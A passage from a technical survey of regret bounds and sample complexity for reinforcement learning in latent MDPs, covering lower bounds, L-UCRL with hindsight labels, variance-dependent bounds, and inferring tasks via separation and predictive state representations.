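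The clustering methods for long episodes don't help either, because the learner can't leave the sink and so learns nothing more from a longer episode. The tasks also behave identically at many state-action pairs. Even when tasks share their transitions and differ only in rewards, the number of episodes needed can be exponential in the number of tasks.

### Counting the episodes

Suppose the right sequence is equally likely to be any of the A^M possibilities. Until the learner plays it, each episode rules out at most the sequence just played. After n episodes the learner has tried at most n sequences, so the probability that it has played the right one is at most n/A^M. Even if it can make one more guess at the end, it needs about A^M/2 episodes to have an even chance of naming the right sequence.

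This gives the exponential factor. The factor 1/ε² comes from making the reward noisy. Suppose every episode ends with a reward of 1 with probability ½, whether or not the learner fell, except that the right sequence in task 1 raises this probability to ½ + Δ. The right sequence then has an expected reward of ½ + Δ/M, compared with ½ for every other sequence. A single success no longer identifies the right sequence, so the learner has to play it many times to notice the difference.

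How many times follows from an information argument, which Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective Side Information for Latent MDPs*, set out for a closely related instance. Compare the latent MDP with a reference model in which no sequence is special and the final reward is always a fair coin. The KL divergence between the data from the two models, which measures the total evidence for telling them apart, is a sum over sequences:

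Σ (expected number of plays of the sequence) × (KL divergence from one play).

The expected numbers of plays are those in the reference model. Every wrong sequence contributes zero, because its observations have the same distribution in both models. One play of the right sequence contributes about 2Δ²/M, since the learner is in task 1 with probability 1/M and the divergence between a fair coin and one with bias Δ is about 2Δ². The learner can't reliably tell the models apart until the sum reaches a constant c, so it must play the right sequence at least about cM/(2Δ²) times.

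In the reference model, though, nothing directs the learner to any particular sequence. It divides K episodes among A^M sequences, so at least half of them get no more than 2K/A^M plays on average. If the right sequence is one of these, the learner needs

K ≥ cMA^M / (4Δ²).

Setting Δ = 2Mε puts this in terms of the tolerance ε. The right sequence is then better than the others by 2ε, so a policy within ε of the best must play it at least half the time. The requirement becomes K ≥ cA^M/(16Mε²). Kwon and colleagues write A^M/ε², where ε is the change in task 1's reward. Averaging over tasks divides this change by M, but factors of M are small compared with A^M.

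### From A to SA/M

So far the base of the exponential is A, the number of actions. Kwon and colleagues increase the base by adding states, replacing each state in the row with a tree of states. The learner's actions lead it down the tree the same way in every task, and only the action at the bottom decides whether it moves on or falls. Choosing a branch and then an action therefore works like choosing one action from a longer list.

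For example, a tree of seven states with two actions takes three steps to descend and has eight ways out. In general, a tree of n states has n(A − 1) + 1 ways out, which is at least half of nA. If S states are divided among M trees, each tree has about S/M states, so the learner has on the order of SA/M choices per digit and (SA/M)^M possible sequences. Episodes lengthen only by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the tree size.

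The table below gives the exponential factor for an environment with SA = 1,000, such as one with 100 states and ten actions. The table omits constants and the division by ε².

| Tasks M | (SA/M)^M, from the theorem | (SA)^M, from the abstract |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250,000 | 1 million |
| 3 | 37 million | 1 billion |
| 5 | 3.2 × 10¹¹ | 10¹⁵ |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 10³⁰ |

A website with a million visits a day would collect 250,000 episodes in six hours, but would need almost 900 years to collect 3.2 × 10¹¹. With ε = 0.1, dividing by ε² multiplies these episode counts by 100. The constants can be significant too. With only two actions, each tree has about nA/2 ways out, which reduces the count by a factor of 2^M, or 32 for five tasks. The last two columns differ by a factor of M^M, which is 4 for two tasks but 3,125 for five.

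### What this means for regret

In the version with a certain reward, the learner loses 1/M in every episode in which it doesn't play the right sequence. The probability that it has found this sequence by episode k is at most k/A^M if the sequence is random. Over K episodes, with K at most A^M/2, the expected regret is therefore at least

K / (2M).

The best policy earns only 1/M per episode, so the learner misses at least half of the reward it could earn. With the trees, this continues until K is of order (SA/M)^M. A learner may happen to try the right sequence first, but no algorithm can guarantee a small average regret on all latent MDPs in fewer episodes.

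Regret that grows as √K is still possible in principle, but with a very large constant. In the noisy version, let g = Δ/M be the loss from playing a wrong sequence. The learner needs at least about A^M/(Mg²) episodes to find the right sequence, and it loses about g in each episode until then. For a given large K, the worst choice of g is about √(A^M/(MK)), which makes the regret of order √(A^M K/M). A bound of the form C√K that covers all latent MDPs therefore needs C to be at least of order √(A^M/M), or √((SA/M)^M/M) with the trees. For SA = 1,000 and five tasks, the second expression is about 250,000. A bound with that constant is uninformative for the first 64 billion episodes, because regret can't exceed K when the total reward per episode is at most 1.

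Measuring regret against a weaker benchmark doesn't avoid the problem. A planner that knows the tasks can always find a memoryless policy worth at least V★/M, but a learner that doesn't know them has no such guarantee. In the version where the reward is certain, a policy that picks actions at random earns V★/A^M, and Kwon and colleagues note that no learner can guarantee a fraction of V★ much larger than (SA)^(−M) within a polynomial number of episodes.

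### Competing only with memoryless policies

The lower bound holds even if the learner only has to match the best memoryless policy, because the best policy in the hard instance plays one fixed action in each state. The difficulty therefore does not come from comparing the learner with the vast number of history-dependent policies.

Liu, Wang and Jin use this to prove a result about games in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022). Their learner plays repeatedly against an opponent and sees the opponent's actions, but not the policy that produced them. It tries to do as well as the best single Markov (memoryless) policy would have done against the same opponent.

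They show that the opponent can simulate a latent MDP by secretly drawing a task before each episode. Each step of the latent MDP takes two steps in the game. In the first, the game records the current state and the learner's action. In the second, the opponent draws the next state and reward using the secret task's probabilities and plays them as its action. The learner learns nothing extra from seeing this action, because it contains only the next state and reward. The opponent needs only one memoryless policy per task.

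For the hard instance, Liu and colleagues take as many tasks as there are steps, so M = H, with a constant number of states and a number of actions proportional to H. The states don't have to multiply with M because their transition probabilities may depend on the time step, so a single state can stand for the whole row. The number of actions grows with H to keep SA/M constant. If the ratio is 4, then

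(SA/M)^M = 4^H.

If the number of actions were fixed, SA/M would fall below 1 for large H and the formula would give no useful bound. But the formula is conservative in this setting, because two states and four actions already allow 4^H sequences when transitions can depend on the time step.

A learner therefore needs on the order of 4^H episodes to get within a constant multiple of 1/H of the best Markov policy. Its regret against that policy is at least of order min(4^H, K)/H. The 1/H is the value of the right sequence, 1/M, as calculated above. The game takes twice as many steps as the latent MDP, so the exponential factor is 2^H when H is the length of the game. For H = 20, 4^H is about 1.1 trillion and 2^H is about 1 million.

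### Why long episodes are not the cause

The factor 4^H is exponential in the episode length H only because the number of tasks M grows with H. For a fixed M, the theorem of Kwon and colleagues does not show that the number of episodes needed grows exponentially in H. Each digit of the code except the last needs another task to cancel its feedback, so M tasks can hide a code of M digits in this way, however long the episode.

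General POMDPs can be much harder. Liu and colleagues describe one with only two hidden states, good and bad, which look the same until the last step. The learner starts in the good state, and a wrong action moves it permanently to the bad one. With four actions at each step, finding the right sequence takes on the order of 4^H episodes. The problem is this hard because the hidden state can change during the episode without the learner noticing, which can't happen in a latent MDP.

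Kwon and colleagues support this distinction with an algorithm for latent MDPs whose tasks are all deterministic. It finds the best policy in at most on the order of H(SA)^M episodes, times a polynomial in M. For a fixed number of tasks, doubling the episode length only doubles this bound.

The algorithm explores one time step at a time. To test an action in a situation it already knows how to reach, it replays the actions that lead there and then tries the new one. It repeats this for on the order of M log M episodes, which is enough to see, with high probability, every outcome that the M equally likely tasks can produce. If the outcome is always the same, the action gives no information about the task, and the algorithm only records the new state. If there are several outcomes, each one rules out at least one task, because a deterministic task can't produce two results from the same action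 in the same state. The algorithm then adds each outcome to a list of distinguishing observations and separately explores the situations that follow it.

Such a split can happen at most M − 1 times in an episode, since each one removes a task. The algorithm therefore only needs to track the current state and a short list of distinguishing observations, not the whole history. The number of combinations of state and list is at most of order (SA)^M, up to a factor polynomial in M, so the algorithm can solve one large ordinary MDP with these combinations as its states.

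This argument fails when transitions are random, because two different outcomes may come from the same task. Kwon and colleagues conjectured that a number of episodes polynomial in (HSA)^M and 1/ε would still be enough for every latent MDP. The first upper bound without assumptions on the tasks came in 2024.

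## 2021 to 2023: Square-root regret when the task is revealed after each episode

The exponential lower bound depends on the learner never finding out which task it faced. In the three-digit example, knowing the task after each episode cut the search from about 1,500 episodes to about 90. Kwon and colleagues show in the same 2021 paper that, in every latent MDP, a learner that sees the task's label after each episode can have regret that grows like √K, with a constant polynomial in M, S, A and H.

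Such labels are sometimes easy to get. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a maze where the hidden task is the goal's position. The learner searches without knowing this position but can find it out afterwards.

### What the label changes

When an episode ends with the label m, the learner can add all H transitions to its records for task m. Let N_m(s,a) be the number of times it has taken action a in state s during episodes of task m. The estimate of T_m(s′|s,a) is the fraction of those times that the next state was s′. There are MSA counts, and each uses data from every past episode of its task.

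Labels remove the need for long episodes that the clustering methods had, because a two-step episode still adds its data to the right task's records. The tasks also don't have to differ by any minimum amount, and can even be identical.

But the learner sees the label too late to use it during the episode, so it still has to choose its actions from the history alone. The benchmark is still V★. The learner also can't choose which task to explore. If it has little data about some state-action pair in task 3, it must play a policy that would reach that pair in task 3, without knowing whether the current task is task 3. It therefore has to plan exploration for all the tasks at once, with a single policy.

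### L-UCRL

Kwon and colleagues' algorithm, L-UCRL (latent upper confidence reinforcement learning), follows the principle of optimism, which is standard for ordinary MDPs. It values every policy as favourably as the data allow, then plays the one with the highest value. If that policy is worse than its optimistic value, the episode must have gone through parts of the model that the learner knew poorly, and the learner now has more data about them.

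Each episode has six steps:

1. Compute estimates of the transition, reward and first-state probabilities of each task from the counts.
2. Work out how wrong the estimates could be. With high probability, the next-state probabilities at (s,a) in task m are within √(c_T/N_m(s,a)) of the truth in ℓ1 distance, where c_T is of order S up to logarithms. The reward probabilities are within √(c_R/N_m(s,a)), with a smaller constant c_R.
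3. Build an optimistic latent MDP. It uses the estimated probabilities but pays an extra reward, or bonus, of H·min(1, √(5(c_R + c_T)/N_m(s,a))) for taking action a in state s in task m. A similar bonus at the start of the episode covers errors in the first-state probabilities.
4. Give this model to the planning oracle, which returns a policy.
5. Play the policy for one episode, without knowing the task.
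6. Read the label and update the counts for that task.

These formulas use Kwon and colleagues' scale, in which each step pays at most 1 and an episode pays at most H.

The error bounds in step 2 define a confidence set of all latent MDPs that are still plausible given the data. Searching this set for the model and policy with the highest value is harder than planning in one latent MDP. L-UCRL uses the bonus instead of this search, so it needs only one call to the oracle per episode.

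The bonus has to be hidden from the player in the optimistic model. If the learner has visited a state-action pair 100 times in task 1 and 400 times in task 2, the bonus is twice as large in task 1. A player who could see it would know the task at once, and the oracle would return a policy that relies on a signal missing from the real environment. The bonus therefore counts towards a policy's value but does not enter the history or the belief. Most planning methods, including point-based value iteration, can handle hidden rewards without modification.

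### Why the usual proof of optimism fails

In an ordinary MDP, the proof that bonuses make a model optimistic works backwards from the last step. If the optimistic value of every possible next state is at least its true value, a large enough bonus at the current state covers the error in the estimated probabilities, so the current state's value is optimistic too.

In a latent MDP, the value after a given history also depends on the belief, and the estimated model leads to a different belief from the true one. In the two-action example, action a pays off with probability 0.9 in task 1 and 0.1 in task 2. Suppose the learner's estimates are 0.8 and 0.2. After one reward from a, the true belief in task 1 is 0.9, but the learner's belief is 0.8. Even if bonuses corrected the value of a in each task to exactly 0.9 and 0.1, the learner would value another play of a at

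0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74,

which is below the true value of 0.82. A bonus for the current state and action can't reliably fix this, because the error in the belief comes from earlier steps and can build up over the episode.

### Optimism through alpha vectors

Kwon and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing the two models one task at a time. They use the quantities α_m(h) from the first section: the expected remaining reward after history h if the task is m and the player continues with its policy. The M values for a given history form an alpha vector, a tool that Smallwood and Sondik introduced for POMDPs in 1973. For a fixed policy that takes action a after history h, in state s,

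α_m(h) = r̄_m(s,a) + Σ R_m(r|s,a) T_m(s′|s,a) α_m(h′),

where r̄_m(s,a) is the mean reward, h′ is h followed by a, r and s′, and the sum runs over all r and s′. The belief does not appear, because α_m(h) already takes the task as given.

The backward argument now works. Write α̃_m for the same quantity in the optimistic model. After the last step, both are zero. Suppose that α̃_m(h′) is at least α_m(h′) for every history h′ that is one step longer than h. Since α_m is never more than H, using estimated probabilities in place of the true ones can lower the right-hand side by at most

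H(2√c_R + √c_T) / √N_m(s,a).

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, 2√c_R + √c_T is at most √(5(c_R + c_T)), hence the 5 in the bonus. The bonus is therefore at least as large as the error, so α̃_m(h) is at least α_m(h). If the bonus has reached its cap of H, it is at least α_m(h) by itself.

At the start of an episode, before the first state appears, the probability of each task is its weight w_m, which is the same in both models. Averaging the alpha vectors with these weights shows that every policy's value for the whole episode is at least as high in the optimistic model as in the true one. This inequality can fail partway through an episode, as the example shows, but regret depends only on the values of whole episodes.

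### From optimism to a regret bound

Let Ṽ_k be the value in the optimistic model of episode k, and let π★ be the best policy. If the oracle is exact, it returns the policy π_k with the highest optimistic value, so

V★ ≤ Ṽ_k(π★) ≤ Ṽ_k(π_k).

The loss in episode k is therefore at most Ṽ_k(π_k) − V(π_k), the amount by which the learner overvalued the policy it played. With an approximate oracle, the same argument with ρ_1V★ − ρ_2 in place of V★ bounds the regret relative to the oracle.

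Kwon and colleagues bound the total overvaluation by a constant multiple of the bonuses along the episodes actually played, plus a lower-order term. Up to logarithms, the n-th visit to a state-action pair in a given task adds about H√(S/n). Over N visits, this sums to at most 2H√(SN). The HK steps are shared among MSA counts, and the total is largest when all the counts are equal. This gives

Regret(K) of order HS√(MA·HK),

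up to constants and logarithms.

For M = 7, S = 15, A = 3 and H = 30, the bound on average regret per episode is about HS√(MAH/K) = 450 × √(630/K), ignoring constants and logarithms. The total reward in an episode is at most 30, and the bound exceeds this for about the first 140,000 episodes, so it is uninformative there. It falls below 1, about 3% of the maximum reward, only after about 1.3 × 10⁸ episodes.

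Labels help much more in larger environments. With 100 states, ten actions and the same M and H, the average regret bound falls below 1 after about 1.9 × 10¹⁰ episodes. Without labels, the formula (SA/M)^M/ε² gives about 10¹⁸ episodes for the same relative accuracy.

Kwon and colleagues tested L-UCRL with labels on random latent MDPs with M = 7, S = 15, A = 3 and H = 30, averaging over ten runs. They planned with Q-MDP, a fast heuristic that chooses actions as if the hidden information would become visible after the next step. The learner converged to the optimal policy despite the short episodes. They also ran the algorithm with inferred labels, which requires further assumptions.

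### Removing most of the dependence on episode length

Zhou and colleagues improved the bound in 2023. They assume that an episode's total reward is at most 1, so Kwon and colleagues' bound has to be divided by H before comparing the two:

- Kwon and colleagues: √(MS²A·HK)
- Zhou and colleagues: √(Var★·MΓSAK) + MS²A

Both leave out constants and logarithms. Γ is the largest number of next states that can follow any state-action pair in any task. It is at most S but often much smaller. In a maze where the player can only move up, down, left or right, it is at most 4.

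Var★ is the largest variance of the total reward that any deterministic policy can produce. Since the total is between 0 and 1, Var★ is at most ¼. It includes randomness from both the draw of the task and the transitions. In the three-digit lock, the right code gives a reward of 1 in one task out of three, so its total reward has variance ⅓ × ⅔ = 2/9 even though nothing within a task is random. If there is only one task and it is deterministic, Var★ is zero and the regret stays below a constant of order S²A, up to logarithms.

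Zhou and colleagues take the maximum over all policies because the alpha vectors of an optimal policy aren't unique. Two policies can be equally good on average but perform differently in a particular task. Taking the maximum makes the bound less sensitive to easy problems than it could be. For example, if the best policy earns almost the same reward every time but some bad policy earns 0 or 1 with equal probability, Var★ is still ¼.

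The new bound depends on H only through logarithms. L-UCRL's bonuses allow for the worst case at every step, as if the next transition could determine all of the remaining reward. This can't happen at every step of an episode whose total reward is at most 1. By the law of total variance, the variance of the total reward is the contribution from the draw of the task and first state, plus the expected contribution from each transition. For any policy, this sum is at most Var★, however long the episode is.

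Zhou and colleagues therefore make the allowance for error at each step proportional to √(ΓV/N), where V is the variance of the next alpha value and N is the visit count. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the sum of these terms over all steps is at most

√(Γ × (sum of 1/N) × (sum of V)).

For one count, the terms 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … add up to about the logarithm of the number of visits, so the sum over all MSA counts is about MSA times a logarithm. The variances add up to about K·Var★ over K episodes. Multiplying these two sums and taking the square root gives √(Var★·MΓSAK).

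For M = 7, S = 15, A = 3 and H = 30, with Var★ = ¼ and Γ = 15, the average regret falls below 1/30 after about 1.3 million episodes. Kwon and colleagues' bound needed about 100 times as many episodes for the same relative accuracy. The new bound also allows an episode's whole reward to arrive in one step, as in a maze with a reward only at the goal, whereas the converted bound of Kwon and colleagues requires the reward at each step to be at most 1/H. However, Zhou and colleagues assume known rewards, although they say their analysis extends to unknown ones.

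Zhou and colleagues give two ways to choose the policy. The first builds a confidence set with a separate error bound for each next-state probability, which is tighter for unlikely next states, and searches it for the model and policy with the highest value. L-UCRL avoids this kind of search. The second adapts monotonic value propagation, an algorithm for ordinary MDPs. It adds a bonus based on the variance of the next alpha value and caps every optimistic alpha value at 1. Raising the next alpha values can reduce their variance and therefore the bonus, which could break the backward proof of optimism. They choose the bonus so that raising these values never lowers the estimate plus the bonus.

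This second method needs a more powerful planner than L-UCRL does, because the bonus depends on the policy that the planner is searching for. An exhaustive search over the actions at every history always works, but there are exponentially many histories. The planner runs less often, however, because the learner computes a new policy only when one of its counts reaches a power of two. This happens in at most about MSA·log₂(HK) episodes, which is about 8,000 of the 1.3 million episodes in the example.

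### A lower bound, and the remaining gap

Zhou and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of √(Var★·MSAK) on all latent MDPs, even with labels. The theorem requires at least six states and two actions, at most ⌊S/2⌋! tasks, and at least on the order of M² + MSA episodes, up to logarithmic factors.

A player who doesn't know the task may have a different best policy, with a different value, from one who does, so the problem can't simply be treated as learning M ordinary MDPs. Zhou and colleagues avoid this difficulty by letting the player identify the task before its actions matter. Each episode begins with an encoding phase, in which the player passes through a few states in an order unique to the task, whatever actions the player takes. Four states can appear in 24 orders, which is more than enough for seven tasks.

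In the guessing phase that follows, the player's actions lead it down a binary tree to a leaf, where it chooses one more action. There are on the order of SA combinations of leaf and action. In each task, one combination earns a reward with probability slightly above ½, and all the others earn it with probability ½. Knowing the right combination for one task gives no information about the right combination for any other.

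Each task gets about K/M episodes and has its own guessing problem, with regret of order √(SA·K/M). Summing over the M tasks gives √(MSAK). If the reward is x instead of 1, the variance is of order x² and the regret scales with x, which accounts for the factor √Var★.

To make this rigorous, Zhou and colleagues turn any algorithm for latent MDPs into an algorithm for one ordinary MDP. They use the real MDP as one of the M tasks and simulate the other M − 1. The algorithm can't distinguish the real task from the simulated ones, so the real task's regret, averaged over all possible instances and positions, is an equal share of the total. If the total were too small, this share would be below the known lower bound for ordinary MDPs.

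The player in this construction knows the task before making any choice that matters, so the lower bound does not rely on the task being hidden. When Γ is a small constant and K is large, the upper bound matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. The worst-case regret when the label is revealed only after the episode is therefore little more than that of learning M separate MDPs.

In general, the two bounds differ by a factor of √Γ, which is about 3.9 if all 15 states can follow every state-action pair and 10 with 100 states. In an ordinary MDP, an algorithm can avoid this factor because its estimates mainly have to be accurate for one set of values, those of the optimal policy. In a latent MDP, no policy has the highest alpha value in every task, so Zhou and colleagues instead control the error in each next-state probability separately. Adding up Γ of these errors introduces the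 factor √Γ. They leave open whether the lower bound can be raised or the upper bound reduced, and expect that reducing the upper bound would take more than the standard optimality conditions for MDPs.

For ordinary MDPs, regret bounds no longer need to depend on H, even logarithmically. In *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove regret of order √(SAK) + S⁸A³, with logarithms of S, A and K but not of H. Their proof relies on the fact that a state's optimal value cannot rise as fewer steps remain, so rounding the values for all H steps to a grid leaves a limited number of distinct vectors, however large H is. This argument does not carry over directly to latent MDPs, where the relevant values depend on the whole history. The improvement is also mainly of theoretical interest unless episodes are extremely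 long. For S = 15 and A = 3, the term S⁸A³ is about 70 billion, and the bound is uninformative until K exceeds that.

### Revealing every hidden state

The same kind of feedback helps in general POMDPs, where the hidden state can change during the episode. *Learning in POMDPs is Sample-Efficient with Hindsight Observability* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) studies learners that see the full sequence of hidden states after each episode. For example, a data-centre scheduler assigns a job to a server without knowing how long the job will take, but finds out when it finishes. A robot may train in a simulator that records every object's exact position and later have to act from camera images alone.

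This removes the difficulty in the POMDP with one good and one bad hidden state, where the learner needed on the order of 4^H episodes to find the right action sequence. After each episode, the learner can now see at which step it entered the bad state, so it can find the right actions one at a time.

Lee and colleagues' algorithm, HOP-B, resembles L-UCRL. It keeps counts for each hidden state and adds two bonuses, one for uncertainty about the transitions and one for uncertainty about which observations each hidden state produces. With X hidden states, Y observations and rewards of at most 1 per step, its regret is of order

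√((XYH⁵ + XAH⁴)K),

up to logarithms and lower-order terms. They also prove that finding a policy within ε of the best can take on the order of XY/ε² episodes, so the dependence on X and Y can't be improved in general. This lower bound holds even if the learner sees each hidden state immediately during training. The final policy has to act on observations alone, and the learner needs that many episodes to find out what the observations imply.

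A latent MDP has X = MS hidden states and Y = S observations. Substituting these values and scaling the total reward to at most 1 gives a bound of √((MS²H³ + MSAH²)K). Lee and colleagues say this matches the bound of Kwon and colleagues apart from the powers of H, but its dependence on the size of the environment is slightly better, with S² + SA in place of S²A. The improvement comes from requiring the estimated transitions to be accurate only for the alpha vectors of the best policy, after every possible history. The number of histories is exponential in H, but only its logarithm enters the error bound, so the proof replaces a factor in the number of states with a factor of H. For long episodes, the 2023 bound of Zhou and colleagues is much smaller.

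*Sample-Efficient Learning of POMDPs with Multiple Observations In Hindsight* (2023) studies the case where, after each episode, the learner gets additional noisy observations of the hidden states rather than the states themselves.

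## 2021: Inferring the task when tasks differ everywhere

Many learners never receive a label. For example, a website's visitors don't reveal their type when they leave. A learner can still infer the task if the events of the episode point clearly enough to one task. Kwon and colleagues (2021) give a condition that makes this possible. They prove that L-UCRL then has the same order of regret as with revealed labels, provided that it starts with an accurate model of the tasks.

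### Separation at every state and action

Write P_m(r,s′|s,a) for the probability that, in task m, taking action a in state s gives reward r and leads to state s′. A latent MDP is δ-strongly separated if, for every two tasks m and j and at every state-action pair,

Σ |P_m(r,s′|s,a) − P_j(r,s′|s,a)| ≥ δ,

where the sum runs over all rewards and next states. This is an ℓ1 distance, so δ is at most 2. The two-action example satisfies the condition with δ = 1.2, because its tasks differ by 1.6 for action a and by 1.2 for action b.

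Every step of an episode then gives evidence about the task. Suppose the true task is m, and compare how likely the episode is in task m and in some other task j. Leaving aside the first state, the logarithm of the ratio is

Σ_t ln [P_m(r_t,s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t) / P_j(r_t,s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)].

The policy cancels out, as it does in the belief update. The average of each term is a KL divergence, which is at least half the squared ℓ1 distance by Pinsker's inequality. The expected evidence for the true task is therefore at least Hδ²/2 under any policy.

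With δ = 0.5 and H = 30, this is 3.75, or odds of about 43 to 1 against any one alternative. If there are seven equally likely tasks and the evidence against each of the other six is exactly this strong, the belief in the true task is 0.88. Increasing H to 100 raises the odds to about 270,000 to 1. Separation can therefore replace a label only if episodes are also long enough for the evidence to outweigh chance.

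The condition covers every state-action pair because a learner that minimises regret chooses its policy to earn reward. If the tasks differed at only a few pairs, the learner might settle on a policy that never visits them, and its episodes would give no evidence about the task. The hidden combination lock fails the condition because all its tasks behave identically once the learner reaches the sink.

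### From likelihoods to fractional counts

The learner doesn't know the true probabilities, so it has to infer each episode's task from its current estimates P̂_m. If it has never recorded a particular transition in task 3, its estimate of that transition's probability may be zero. A single occurrence of the transition would then rule out task 3, even if every other step of the episode favoured that task.

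Kwon and colleagues therefore smooth the estimates. With rewards of 0 or 1 there are 2S possible outcomes of a step, and they replace each estimated probability p by α + (1 − 2αS)p, where α is a small positive number. The smoothed probabilities still add up to 1, but none is below α, so no single step can shift the evidence between two tasks by more than ln(1/α). At the end of the episode, the learner computes

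p̂_m = Π_t [α + (1 − 2αS) P̂_m(r_t,s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)]

for each task and divides by the total over all tasks, which gives an inferred belief b̂(m).

L-UCRL uses this belief in place of the label. Each transition now adds b̂(m) to the counts for every task m, instead of adding 1 for the true task and 0 for the others. If b̂ is 0.97 for task 1 and 0.03 for task 2, and the episode visited some state-action pair twice, the learner adds 1.94 to task 1's count for that pair and 0.06 to task 2's. The rest of the algorithm, including the bonuses and the call to the planning oracle, stays the same.

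This is an online form of expectation-maximisation (EM), the method that Kausik and colleagues use to refine their clusters. Computing b̂ is the expectation step, and updating the estimates from the new counts is the maximisation step. Ordinary EM goes through a fixed dataset repeatedly, whereas the online version processes each episode once, when it arrives.

EM can get stuck because the model and the beliefs depend on each other. Suppose the learner starts with identical estimates and counts for all M tasks. Each episode is then equally likely under every task, so b̂(m) is always 1/M, every task's counts grow by the same amount, and the estimates stay identical. In the two-action example, both actions would come to look like fair coins in both tasks, and the learner would have no reason to prefer the best policy.

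### The local guarantee

The theorem of Kwon and colleagues avoids this trap by assuming a good start. It has four conditions:

1. The latent MDP is δ-strongly separated.
2. The smoothing parameter satisfies α ln(1/α) ≤ δ²/(200S).
3. For every task, the starting estimates of the first-state probabilities, and of the next-state and reward probabilities at every state-action pair, are within δ²/(200 ln(1/α)) of the truth in ℓ1 distance.
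4. The episode length H exceeds C ln²(1/α) ln(HK/η)/δ⁴, where C is an absolute constant.

With probability at least 1 − η, the regret relative to the planning oracle is then of order

HS√(MA·HK),

up to logarithms, when each step pays at most 1. This is the same bound as with revealed labels.

The starting model has to be accurate to order δ², not just δ, because each step gives evidence of order δ². An error of ε in the estimated probabilities can distort the evidence by up to ε ln(1/α) per step, and this distortion must stay well below the true signal. Even with this distortion, the expected evidence is at least Hδ²/8. The proof bounds the random variation around the expected evidence by about ln(1/α)√(H ln(HK/η)). Condition 4 follows from requiring Hδ²/8 to exceed this bound.

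That bound on the variation assumes every step could shift the evidence by the full ln(1/α), but a step usually shifts it very little when two tasks are similar. Kwon and colleagues suspected that shorter episodes would suffice, and Chen and colleagues later proved a learning guarantee that requires an episode length of only order 1/δ², up to logarithmic factors.

When all four conditions hold, the learner's belief in the true task is at least 1 − (η/HK)⁴ with high probability. The learner then gives negligible total weight to the wrong tasks over all K episodes, so its counts are almost the same as they would be with labels, and the earlier regret proof applies with tiny corrections. The starting model only has to be good enough to recognise tasks, so a learner that planned with it and never updated it could still lose a constant amount of reward per episode.

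The guarantee is local, so it does not cover a learner whose starting model is further from the truth. The required accuracy is also very high. For S = 15 and δ = 0.5, condition 2 needs α of about 7 × 10⁻⁶, and condition 3 then allows an ℓ1 error of about 0.0001. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a learner with labels would need about 1.4 billion visits to each state-action pair in each task to reach this accuracy. The factors of 200 come from a proof that Kwon and colleagues did not try to optimise, so the true requirement may be much weaker.

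Kwon and colleagues point out that Condition 4 improves on the older clustering methods mainly in large environments. With C = 1, A = 3, η = 0.01 and a million episodes, it requires about 67,000 steps in the example above, compared with 2,700 under the clustering formula S²A/δ². With 10,000 states and ten actions, it requires about 170,000 steps, while the clustering formula gives 4 billion.

The number of episodes K also appears in condition 4. For a fixed episode length H, the theorem therefore covers only a limited number of episodes, although this limit grows exponentially with H. Beyond this limit, the learner may occasionally assign an episode to the wrong task. EM may still converge, as it can from a good start in simpler problems, such as mixtures of well-separated Gaussian distributions, even though some data points remain ambiguous. Kwon and colleagues leave open whether their online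 version also converges, which is harder to analyse because the learner may change its policy after every episode.

### Predicting outcomes without knowing the tasks

Without a starting model, the learner can't form beliefs about which task it faces until it has learned the tasks, but it needs those beliefs to learn them. Kwon and colleagues avoid this circularity with a predictive state representation (PSR), an idea Littman and Sutton introduced in 2002. A PSR describes a system by the probabilities of future observations and doesn't refer directly to its hidden part. The learner can estimate these probabilities by pooling all its episodes, without first sorting them by task.

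The two ingredients are short histories and tests. A test is a sequence of actions together with particular rewards and next states, and it succeeds if those outcomes follow when the learner takes those actions. For each state s, the learner builds a table with a row for each test and a column for each short history that ends in s. The entry for test τ and history h is the probability of seeing h and then passing τ:

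Σ_m w_m P_m(h) P_m(τ|s).

Each task contributes one product of a column and a row, so the rank of the table is at most M. In the two-action example, take "a gives a reward" and "a gives no reward" as both the histories and the tests. The table is

| | Reward first | No reward first |
|---|---|---|
| Reward second | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| No reward second | 0.09 | 0.41 |

The matrix's singular values, which measure how much it varies in each independent direction, are 0.50 and 0.32. If both actions had 50/50 outcomes in every task, every entry would be 0.25 and the second singular value would be zero. The nonzero second value is evidence of a second task.

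The method needs two rank conditions at every state. The M lists of test probabilities, one per task, must be linearly independent, with an M-th singular value of at least σ_τ. The table must have an M-th singular value of at least σ_h times the probability of reaching that state, which ensures that the histories also vary enough.

Separation does not imply these conditions. Suppose three tasks share a single action, which gives a reward with probability 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 depending on the task. Any two tasks differ by at least 0.6 in ℓ1 distance, but the middle task's one-step predictions are the average of the other two, so a table of one-step tests has rank 2. Two-step tests raise the rank to 3, because two rewards in a row have probability 0.25 in the middle task, while the average over the other two is 0.34. In the worst case, tests may need M steps or more, but Kwon and colleagues assume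 that some constant length l is enough.

The learner then adds a third kind of data, in which one extra step separates the history from the test. From these tables it can compute, for each action and outcome, an M × M matrix of the form

B = G_{s′} D G_s⁻¹.

Here D is a diagonal matrix containing the probability of the outcome in each task, and the G matrices are unknown. Multiplying by D is the Bayesian update of the belief before normalisation, so B performs the same update in transformed coordinates. When the learner multiplies the matrices along an episode, each G cancels with the next G⁻¹. The learner can therefore predict the next outcome after any history, although it can't read off the belief or the tasks.

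Kwon and colleagues prove that the learner can predict H-step episodes to within ε in ℓ1 distance, under any policy, after a number of short episodes of order

[M A^(2l+1) H² / (p σ_τ² σ_h² ε²)] × (S + A^l/σ_h²),

up to logarithms, where p is the smallest probability, over all states, that a sampled history ends there. Halving both σ_τ and σ_h can multiply this number by as much as 64.

### Clustering the predictions and matching the labels

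The learner can recover the tasks from these predictions. It plays a long episode up to the second-to-last step and uses the PSR to predict the outcome of each action there. By then, because the tasks are separated, the true belief puts almost all its weight on the task that is running, so the prediction is close to that task's probabilities. At a given state s, predictions from episodes in the same task are almost identical, while those from different tasks are at least about δ apart. If the errors are well below δ, the predictions at s form M distinct clusters, whose centres are estimates of P_m(r,s′|s,a).

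Unlike in the clustering methods of 2013 and 2015, the learner needs each episode only to identify the task, because the PSR, estimated from data pooled across episodes, provides the probabilities.

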